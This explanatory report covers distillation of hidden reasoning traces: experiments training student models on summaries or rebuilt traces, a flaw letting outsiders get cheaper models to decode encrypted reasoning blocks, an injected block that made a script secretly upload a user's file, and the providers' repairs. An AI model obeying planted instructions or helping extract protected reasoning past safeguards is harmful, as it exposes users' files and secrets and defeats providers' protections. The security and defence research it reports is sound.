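Distillers can often do without log-probabilities, because a student model can learn much of the same material from text. Hiding the reasoning trace restricts them more, since it removes the most instructive text. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each trained students on full traces and on summaries, and the students that saw only summaries generally did worse. Two academic teams had another model rebuild the missing reasoning, then trained students on the result. One team found that the rebuilt traces gave students very roughly half the benefit of the originals. The other found that they gave nearly all of it when the students were then trained with reinforcement learning.

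### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of an example more probable. If x is the question, t the trace and y the answer, a student trained on answers alone and a student trained on traces have these losses:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{trace}} = -\log p(t \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, t)$$

The second loss covers many more tokens, but each one is easier to predict from those before it. A student that sees only the answer, 21, has to get from 1071 and 462 to their greatest common divisor in one step. The trace breaks this into three divisions, 1071 by 462, 462 by 147, and 147 by 21. A student that can already divide only needs to learn which division comes next, and the same rule works for other pairs of numbers.

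A student trained on traces also learns to write out its reasoning on new problems. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a student that writes 2,000 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers immediately.

Long problems add another reason. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step solution correctly 36% of the time. If it learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, this rises to 60%. Full traces contain false starts and repairs that the student can imitate, but summaries usually leave them out.

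In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much text a summary omits. OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of GPT-5.4 mini but reports how many reasoning tokens it charged for. The typical summary had about 592 tokens, and the typical trace was 4.2 times as long as its summary. This suggests that traces had about 2,500 tokens and that summaries omitted about three quarters of the text.

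The quarter that remains may not be the useful part. One of the paper's examples asks for the number k that makes k(1, 2) + (−3, 2) parallel to (1, 2) − 3(−3, 2). GPT-5.4 mini's answer works out that the second vector is (10, −4) and that setting the two in proportion gives k = −1/3. The summary only lists a plan to compute both vectors, set up the proportion and solve, without giving any results. A student trained to reproduce it would learn to list steps without carrying them out. Other summaries are more informative, like Anthropic's summary of Euclid's algorithm, which included every division.

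### The developers' comparisons

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher and tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. Luck in the choice of problems would rarely produce a gap this large, but chance differences between the two training runs could explain part of it.

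How much protection the 8.6 points represent depends on the student's score before training, which 许 doesn't give. If the student started at 40%, the summaries raised its score by 31.8 points and the full traces by 40.4, so the summaries provided 79% of the benefit and hiding the traces barely hindered the distiller. If it started at 70%, the gains were 1.8 and 10.4 points, so the summaries provided only 17% of the benefit and hiding the traces worked rather well.

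OpenAI's cyber experiment, published in November, made the same comparison. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the fullest account of the scores. The teacher was a model in the Astra class, OpenAI's strongest line, and both students started as copies of a single model. Besides the ExploitBench results discussed earlier, the table includes results from a second security test, SEC-bench Pro, and the scores before reinforcement learning. The largest reasoning allowance was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count.

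| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowance | Summaries | Full traces | Advantage of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
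| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

Reinforcement learning did not remove the advantage of full traces. At the largest allowance, the gap grew on ExploitBench and shrank on SEC-bench Pro. If light reinforcement learning made the original traces unnecessary, both gaps should have shrunk considerably.

But reinforcement learning raised the scores by more than the choice of training text did. On both tests, the student trained on summaries finished well above the other student's score before reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, it rose from 1.5% to 30.6%. The low score straight after fine-tuning suggested that the summaries had taught it almost nothing, but it had learned enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

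When OpenAI raised the reasoning allowance from about 16,000 tokens to about 520,000, the student trained on full traces gained 22.4 points on ExploitBench, while the one trained on summaries gained 8.2. Full traces apparently taught the student to make good use of long reasoning. Reasoning at length probably hurt it at the small allowance, where it may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. A distiller might therefore lose little by training on summaries if the goal is a cheap model that answers quickly, but would lose more if the goal is a model that works for hours on a hard security problem.

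Neither 许 nor 日本時事新聞 gives the untrained student's score, the student's size or the number of training examples. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures. O'Shei describes the reinforcement learning as lightweight, so a distiller with a bigger budget might get a different result.

Neither report mentions a student trained on rebuilt traces. The developers measured the effect of training a student directly on the summaries, which is the crudest way to use them.

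### Rebuilding traces from summaries and answers

A rebuilt trace can't reveal anything about the hidden trace beyond what the answer and summary already contain. The model that rebuilds the trace fills in the rest using what it has learned about reasoning. That may be enough, because the student needs good reasoning that leads from the question to the answer, and it matters little whether the teacher reasoned the same way. Such reasoning is also easier to produce when the model is given the answer.

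Zhang and colleagues trained a model, the rebuilder, specifically to reconstruct reasoning traces, and called the method Trace Inversion. They took an open reasoning model whose traces are visible, summarised the traces, and trained the rebuilder to produce each trace from its question, summary and answer. They then applied the rebuilder to the outputs of the teacher they wanted to copy. They also trained a version that works from questions and answers alone.

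The questions came from OpenThoughts, a public collection covering mathematics, science, programming and logic. The team used 10,000 to train the rebuilder and a separate 10,000 to query the teacher. The students were two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

The first teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose visible traces could be compared directly with the rebuilt ones. A real distiller would usually train the rebuilder on traces from a model weaker than the teacher, so the team used traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model scores 32.6% on JEEBench, a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics, while R1 scores 87.1%. The table shows percentage scores with this rebuilder on JEEBench and two other tests, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

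| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| The small model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers alone | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
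| Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| R1's full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Before this training, Qwen already scored 71.2% on MATH500, and even R1's full traces raised that by only one point. With so little benefit to reproduce, the table's first column can't show whether rebuilt traces are a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had optimised the model for this test.

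JEEBench is more informative. Full traces raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points and rebuilt traces raised it by 8.0, or 52% of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen's 36.3% with rebuilt traces as matching its 43.7% with full traces, which is too generous because nearly half the improvement is missing. Rebuilt traces gave 47% of the benefit for Qwen on LiveCodeBench and 46% for Llama on MATH500. On JEEBench, Llama did slightly better with rebuilt traces than with full ones, though full traces had improved its score by only 7.2 points.

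Summaries helped the rebuilder a lot here. Traces rebuilt from answers alone raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 1.4 points, compared with 8.0 when the rebuilder also had summaries, and didn't improve Llama's score at all. A provider could therefore have made this attack much less useful by withholding its summaries as well as its traces, at least if the distiller had only a weak rebuilder.

### What the attack on GPT-5.4 mini showed

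The second teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, was a commercial model with hidden traces. The 10,000 queries cost $173.28. This experiment produced the most striking comparison. Qwen scored 19.8% on MATH500 after training on summaries and answers, and 76.0% after training on rebuilt traces.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
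| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Rebuilt traces, rebuilder trained on the small model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, rebuilder trained on R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Rebuilt from answers alone, rebuilder trained on R1 | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
| R1's full traces, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

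The untrained student scored 71.2%. Training on the summaries cut its score to 19.8%, while training on the rebuilt traces raised it to 76.0%, a gain of only 4.8 points. Most of the gap between the two trained students therefore comes from the harm the summaries did. The student trained on summaries scored 1.6% on JEEBench, which is below what guessing should achieve because many of the questions are multiple choice, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the test could mark. R1's summaries, which the researchers had generated with another model, did far less damage. A student this broken is a poor baseline because any distiller who tested it would change the training.

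It is also unclear how much the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini and how much from R1, because the more successful rebuilder had been trained on R1's traces. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, and training on R1's traces alone gave Qwen the same score on JEEBench and Llama higher scores on both tests. A distiller with access to R1 therefore had little to gain from GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect their method to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any open model the distiller has.

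The row for the weaker rebuilder comes closer to that situation, and it shows only small improvements over the untrained students, of 2.0 and 3.3 points for Qwen and 6.2 and 0.2 points for Llama. On MATH500, Llama scored slightly higher, at 48.8%, when it was trained on the small model's own traces, without any outputs from OpenAI's model. The Qwen results are better evidence for the attack. Training on the small model's own traces reduced Qwen's JEEBench score to 19.7%, while training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs raised it to 31.6%, so those outputs clearly helped.

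Differences of a few points may be noise. Zhang and colleagues report different scores for what appear to be identical setups: 76.0% and 77.6% for Qwen on MATH500, and 19.9% and 15.5% for Llama on JEEBench. Errors of this size shouldn't account for the large gaps in these tables, but they might account for the small improvements from the weaker rebuilder.

Hiding the summary made less difference when the rebuilder was strong. With the rebuilder trained on R1 working from answers alone, Qwen still reached 41.6% on JEEBench, only 2.1 points below its score with summaries. GPT-5.4 mini's answers can contain a compact solution, as in the vector problem, and a rebuilder that reasons well can fill in the rest. A provider could shorten the answers too, but that would inconvenience ordinary customers much more than hiding a summary.

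### When rebuilt traces help and when they hurt

With R1 as the teacher and a rebuilder trained on R1's traces, some students did better when trained on rebuilt traces than on the originals. Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on traces rebuilt from answers alone, compared with 59.6% after training on R1's full traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's traces contain dead ends that add noise to training, while a rebuilder given the answer writes a clean path to it. This is plausible for competition mathematics, but clean traces could be a weakness on tasks that take hours, where a model has to detect that an approach is failing and try another. Because the rebuilder doesn't need to search for the answer, its traces may teach the student little about searching.

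Programming results were disappointing for every kind of trace. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 13.1% to 9.8% with R1's full traces and to 8.8% with the weaker rebuilder's version of them. The researchers attribute this to the mathematical style of the reasoning and a mismatch with the test's required format. In another experiment, with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, they removed the rebuilt reasoning from the programming examples, leaving only the answers. Llama's score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. So the rebuilt reasoning lowered performance on easy programming problems and helped somewhat on hard ones.

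A distiller can get around some of these problems by combining training materials. When the researchers added R1's own traces to the training data, Llama's MATH500 score rose from 50.2% to 57.6%, and the model kept most of its improvement on HumanEval+. This required no further queries to GPT-5.4 mini.

A rebuilt trace's similarity to the original is a poor guide to its usefulness for training. With the weaker rebuilder, the word overlap with R1's traces was 52.8 on a 100-point scale when the rebuilder had summaries and 49.0 when it didn't. Yet training on the traces rebuilt with summaries improved Qwen's JEEBench score nearly six times as much. Much of the overlap probably comes from phrases and symbols that appear in almost any mathematical working.

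### What happens after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues used a simpler rebuilder and then continued training the student. They gave the summary and answer to an ordinary open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and had it write out the full reasoning without training it for the task. Zhang and colleagues had found this approach inadequate because an untrained Qwen wrote only about 1,000 tokens when rebuilding R1's traces, which averaged about 6,100. But they judged the rebuilt traces by their resemblance to R1's, which is weak evidence of how well a student learns from them.

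In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, and the student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Another Qwen model summarised the teacher's traces, describing every step and giving the key results but leaving out full derivations. Javaheri and colleagues chose a student from a different family because a real distiller's model would usually differ from the teacher, and because some Qwen models improve so easily under reinforcement learning that their gains can be misleading. All the questions were mathematical.

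Immediately after fine-tuning, the student trained on rebuilt traces did worse than the one trained on the originals. Reinforcement learning then removed essentially all of the difference on MATH500 and Minerva, another mathematics test. Both students finished clearly ahead of one that had not learned from the teacher, which shows that the student learned something from the rebuilt traces that it would not have learned from reinforcement learning alone.

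The result fits their earlier finding that distillation raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Rebuilt traces can contain clumsy or wrong steps and still provide enough correct solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. The team saw much the same recovery when they trained students on text they had mildly altered to hinder distillation.

They then tried three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Claude's summaries were the shortest, GPT-5 mini's were the most verbose, and Gemini's included many remarks about checking the work. The rebuilder first rewrote the summaries in a common style and then expanded them. The researchers had also extracted full traces from the Claude and GPT-5 mini services, so they could repeat the comparison for those two models. Again, students trained on rebuilt and full traces performed similarly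 after reinforcement learning. The Gemini result has no full-trace comparison because Google had already blocked the extraction method.

This is stronger evidence against relying on summaries than the results without reinforcement learning, because it follows the training order that serious developers use. Still, a student with 3 billion parameters may be too small to benefit from whatever the original traces contain and the rebuilt ones lack. It evidently benefited from distillation, but distillation makes a much larger difference than the choice between two kinds of trace. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student can fail to make full use of a much stronger teacher, which is consistent with this explanation.

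The choice of tests may also make the rebuilt traces look slightly better than they are. Javaheri and colleagues left GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, out of the main comparison because they were mainly interested in hard problems. They report that students trained on rebuilt traces sometimes lost more of their earlier ability on GSM8K than students trained on full traces did. That loss would matter to a distiller building a general-purpose model.

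The main comparison also doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the rebuilder's. The rebuilder was the same size as the student but had already been instruction-trained, so the student might have learned something from the rebuilder's own reasoning. Training a student on reasoning that the rebuilder wrote without the teacher's summaries or answers would show how much.

### Do the results conflict?

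The developers and the academics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI compared full traces with raw summaries. Both academic teams found that a student model trained by imitation alone usually learns more from full traces than from substitutes, and in Trace Inversion's tests, training on raw summaries was sometimes worse than no training. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the advantage of full traces remains when a distiller rebuilds the traces and then adds reinforcement learning.

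| Experiment | Tasks | Compared with full traces | Reinforcement learning | Advantage of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Software problems | Raw summaries | Not stated | 8.6 points |
| OpenAI | Programming and security | Raw summaries | Light | 7.8 to 9.8 points at the largest allowance |
| Trace Inversion, with R1 as the teacher | Mathematics, science and programming | Rebuilt traces, weaker rebuilder | None | −0.4 to 9.4 points |
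| Untrained rebuilder, small Llama student | Mathematics | Rebuilt traces | Full | Essentially none |

Rebuilding probably accounts for a good part of the difference. In the R1 experiment, Qwen scored 24.0% on JEEBench with raw summaries and 43.7% with full traces, and rebuilding closed 62% of that gap. For Llama on MATH500, it closed only 32% of the gap. If rebuilding also closed half of Anthropic's gap, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 71.8% to about 76%. This is only a guess, since it applies a result from short exam questions to long programming tasks.

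The amount of reinforcement learning may explain much of the rest. OpenAI's light version left a clear gap. A longer run might have narrowed it, although the gap on ExploitBench had been growing. Long runs are also much more expensive on security work than on mathematics. At the largest allowance, 64 attempts at a single task could use 33 million tokens, by OpenAI's weighted count. A distiller paying for such runs has a strong reason to want the better starting point that full traces provide.

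Agentic coding differs from mathematics in more than length. A mathematics problem usually has one short answer that a program can check. In agentic coding, the model reads files, runs commands and responds to the results. A distiller sees these actions even when the reasoning is hidden, so a rebuilder would have a good deal to work with. But it would have to explain each action without access to the options the teacher had rejected. Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to work here too, but their experiments covered only mathematics, and the weak programming results from Trace Inversion are a reason for caution.

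The student's strength could affect the result in either direction. Anthropic's student solved 71.8% of its software problems even after training on summaries, so it was almost certainly far more capable than the small models in the academic experiments. A strong student may learn from useful details in an original trace that a small one would miss. But it may also need those details less, because it can fill in the missing steps itself, and it could rebuild reasoning much better than a model with 3 billion parameters.

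On balance, the academic results make it likely that a summary protects much less than the developers' comparisons suggest, at least for mathematics and other problems with easily checked answers. For long programming and security tasks, OpenAI's result is the best available evidence. It favours hiding the trace, but only against a distiller who doesn't try to rebuild the reasoning.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

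A better experiment would train every student on the same questions, answers and actions from the teacher, and vary only the reasoning text. It would need at least six students, all starting from the same model and receiving the same amount of reinforcement learning.

| What the student trains on before reinforcement learning | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How far reinforcement learning gets without a teacher |
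| The rebuilder's own reasoning, written without the teacher's outputs | How much the rebuilder contributes by itself |
| The teacher's answers and actions | The value of the output that a provider cannot easily hide |
| The same, with raw summaries | The value of summaries to a careless distiller |
| The same, with rebuilt traces | The value of summaries to a competent distiller |
| The same, with full traces | The most that hiding the trace could protect |

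Every student should be trained on outputs from the same number of queries, even though the student with full traces then gets several times as much text. A distiller pays for the hidden reasoning tokens anyway, so equal numbers of queries cost about the same. Giving every student the same number of tokens would instead test whether students learn more per token from original reasoning than from summaries.

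The questions should include many that the teacher can solve and the rebuilder cannot. Otherwise the rebuilder can solve them itself in place of the teacher, as R1 may have done for GPT-5.4 mini. The tests should cover mathematics and agentic coding at several reasoning allowances, since OpenAI's result reversed when the allowance was small. Researchers should also measure the scores at several points during reinforcement learning. If the gap between students trained on rebuilt traces and those trained on full traces was still narrowing at the end, a longer run might close it, whereas a constant gap would suggest that students had learned something lasting from the original traces.

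Each student would need several training runs, because the differences being measured are often no larger than the gap between Llama's two JEEBench scores. Repeating all the runs with different numbers of queries would make it possible to calculate the query ratio directly.

OpenAI and Anthropic could run this experiment on their own models fairly easily, since they have the full traces and have already trained some of the students. An outside team could use an open-weight teacher such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss and generate its own summaries. The main obstacle for outsiders would be the cost of training a large student with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues could not afford to do this beyond 3 billion parameters.

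## Recovery of hidden reasoning from deployed services, and the repairs

The experiments on summaries assume that a distiller can't read the teacher's full reasoning trace. For part of 2026, this assumption was false for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their customers already held the traces in encrypted form, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider could get the companies' own models to decode them.

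### Why customers hold the encrypted trace

If a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and then for their least common multiple, the model can reuse its working from the first question, but only if that working is kept between the two requests. The three companies have the customer's program keep it, in the encrypted reasoning block. Storing every customer's traces would cost the provider money and complicate the API.

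Each encrypted block also has an authentication code, which the provider computes from the block with a secret key to reveal any tampering. Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers had not tied a block to the conversation, account or model that produced it, and their tests suggested that each provider used a single key for all its blocks. The service would therefore accept a genuine block almost anywhere, so the researchers did not have to defeat the encryption or the authentication.

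Most damagingly, a weak model could read a strong model's reasoning. Providers train their strongest models not to disclose their reasoning traces, but cheaper models from the same company often had less of this training. The researchers could therefore get a cheaper model to copy out the trace without having to overcome the strong model's safeguards.

The providers had a reason to make blocks portable, since portability lets a customer switch models mid-conversation without losing the reasoning so far. In July 2026, every Google model tested could read every other's blocks. The same was true at Anthropic, except that no other Claude model could read blocks from Claude Fable 5. At OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier generations, but the older models could read only their own.

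In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green warned the companies that customers could reuse blocks outside their original conversations. Panfilov and colleagues report that, by Green's account, the companies did not acknowledge that this had any security implications.

### How much the flaw exposed

Without the original traces, the researchers could not check the recovered text word for word. Instead, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the API had reported for 120 programming problems, and the two usually matched closely. A close match rules out a short summary, but the recovered text could still be made up and happen to be about the right length.

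Public logs provide better evidence. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, and these can include encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, which programs use to log in to services. Many of the personal details belonged to invented people in test scenarios, but genuine users' sessions alone exposed 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

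Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked something sensitive. These figures are approximate because a language model did the labelling.

Counting other kinds of sensitive detail, the researchers recovered 704 items from genuine users' blocks. Of these, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the same logs. This is good evidence that the recovered text was largely real, because a model inventing the reasoning would be unlikely to produce so many matching names and passwords. The other 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have remained there after users removed them from the visible text. Users who asked a model to clean up a log before publishing it were particularly exposed, because the model tended to list the secrets in its reasoning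 while deciding what to delete.

A block could also carry hidden instructions. In one test, the researchers planted a block in a conversation and then asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the file to an outside server, and a user would have seen no warning of this in the visible conversation.

The main attraction for distillers was the low price. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces of up to 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720, or seven cents per trace, on top of the original queries. Some OpenAI blocks needed several attempts. While the flaw remained open, a distiller could get full traces with the same number of queries to the teacher as if the provider had shown them openly, plus some extra requests to a cheaper model. A distiller who used other people's published logs needed no queries to the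 teacher at all, so a provider watching only its strongest model for suspicious requests would not have detected this.

### The campaigns that providers reported

People outside academia also sought Claude's reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had used resellers that run large networks of accounts.

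| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer use and vision; later, reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
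| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Most of this traffic probably had little to do with hidden reasoning. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges, and it wanted programming and tool use, where much of the useful material is visible in the model's code and commands. DeepSeek used two techniques that don't require access to the hidden trace. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, so the teacher itself rebuilt the trace. It also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, much as Hong and colleagues did in their experiments.

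Moonshot was the exception. In a later phase, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic doesn't say what method Moonshot used or how many traces it obtained.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. Its post lists the types of evidence but not the evidence itself, and includes no reply from the accused companies. Metadata that points to named employees is fairly convincing evidence that those people used Claude, but weaker evidence of what their employers did with the outputs. The case against MiniMax looks the strongest, because Anthropic watched the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. During the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

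The total of 16 million is harder to assess. It could be too high, because resellers mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated them. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any accounts Anthropic failed to detect. Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls on chips, which is another reason to want the underlying data.

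OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences. It also mentioned accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, which is a rather loose link.

OpenAI's account of 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerns hidden reasoning more directly. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, about when Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests. The operators manipulated interactions with the models to obtain the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. This description fits the portable blocks, though it fits other methods too. OpenAI called the activity consistent with adversarial distillation, but that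 doesn't establish that anyone trained a model on the results.

The US government joined the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests. They said the campaigns had begun by late 2024, around the time of the anonymous report that rivals were training on o1's outputs, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy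 for developing models.

The advisory adds official support, but it may not be independent confirmation. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice from a security organisation for water utilities, sensibly describes the agencies' claims as allegations.

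When Panfilov and colleagues began the reasoning of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, with a short fragment of a recovered Claude trace, its answers became more like Claude's, and some were almost identical. Training on Claude's outputs could explain this, but language models also tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, and Moonshot's training data could have included Claude's writing from public web pages. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on stolen traces.

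### The repairs

All three providers acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who were then unable to repeat their attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described broader changes. The most important is to make a block useless outside the conversation that produced it. Panfilov and colleagues proposed extending the authentication code to cover the surroundings of the block as well as its contents:

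$$\text{code} = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{block},\ \text{account},\ \text{model},\ \text{hash of the preceding conversation})$$

Here MAC is the function that computes the code, K is the provider's secret key, and a hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. Suppose a customer gets a block for the question about 1071 and 462, then changes 462 to 463 in the earlier message and returns the block. The hash is different, so the code no longer matches, and the customer can't compute a new code without K.

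Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check with much the same effect. Before a Claude model can use an old block, the API verifies that the developer's standing instructions, the available tools and all the preceding messages are unchanged. If any have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. Anthropic introduced the check because distillers had been editing earlier parts of conversations to make Claude print its reasoning. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's similar check always removes the reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. Both checks can disrupt legitimate programs that shorten or edit their conversations.

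On some models, Anthropic has also restricted the use of each block to the account that created it and other accounts in the same organisation. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and continues without it. Had this rule existed earlier, outsiders could not have used their own accounts to decode blocks found in public logs. The rule also makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue old transcripts from a new account.

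Neither check covers every Claude model and customer.

| Model | Conversation must be unchanged | Only the originating or a linked account can use the block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

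Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse from them. This seems a reasonable way to limit the disruption, but a distiller with older accounts could avoid the conversation check on four of the six models.

Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. This addresses the worst part of the original flaw, because an outsider now has to persuade the advanced model itself to reveal its reasoning.

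A customer who changes nothing and stays on the same account may still be able to talk the model into repeating its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning in plain form to continue the conversation. Better encryption can't prevent this. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every such attempt.

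Providers therefore also train models to refuse these requests and screen what the models write. OpenAI now uses classifiers, models trained to recognise particular content, to check the inputs that its models send to customers' tools. Without this check, a model could leave its reasoning out of the visible answer but write it into a command for the customer's software. Anthropic also uses classifiers. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its system is about as robust as its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, with false alarms in under 0.1% of cases. A low false-alarm rate is good for honest customers but doesn't measure how many distillers get through.

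A provider could store traces on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number. Panfilov and colleagues consider this the more thorough repair, though it requires more storage and a more complicated API. A provider could also delete each trace as soon as the model has answered, but the model would then have to redo some of its reasoning on the next turn. With stored traces, a customer might still persuade the model to reveal its earlier reasoning. Deletion would prevent that on later turns, but the model could still reveal its reasoning in the answer it is writing.

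### What the before-and-after figures mean

OpenAI reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier turns succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These are averages over its in-house tests, according to 日本時事新聞.

The 0.2% average doesn't show whether every attack now rarely works or a few still work reliably. Suppose OpenAI tried 500 different attacks equally often. If each one now works once in 500 attempts, a distiller needs about 500 attempts per trace instead of about two, and would probably lose many accounts along the way. If one attack always works and the other 499 never do, the average is the same, but a distiller who finds the working attack needs only one attempt per trace. The figure also covers only attacks that OpenAI's testers thought of, and a distiller can keep inventing new ones.

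GPT-6 Astra came out after OpenAI had blocked the attack that Panfilov and colleagues reported, yet the starting success rate in the tests was 54.0%. Either other methods still worked in September, or the tests left out some of the protections around the live service. In the first case, the August repair had blocked only one of several methods.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) also reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning produced in response to the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The brief was generated automatically, so these two rates deserve some caution, although its other figures match those in O'Shei's report. If the two rates are right, extraction from the current request is now the easier of the two kinds, which makes sense because a distiller can attempt it without reusing an old block.

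Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the 90% to 99% reduction in the headlines. The figure comes from real traffic, which is a better test than an exercise by the provider's own staff because real distillers choose their own methods and have a lot to gain.

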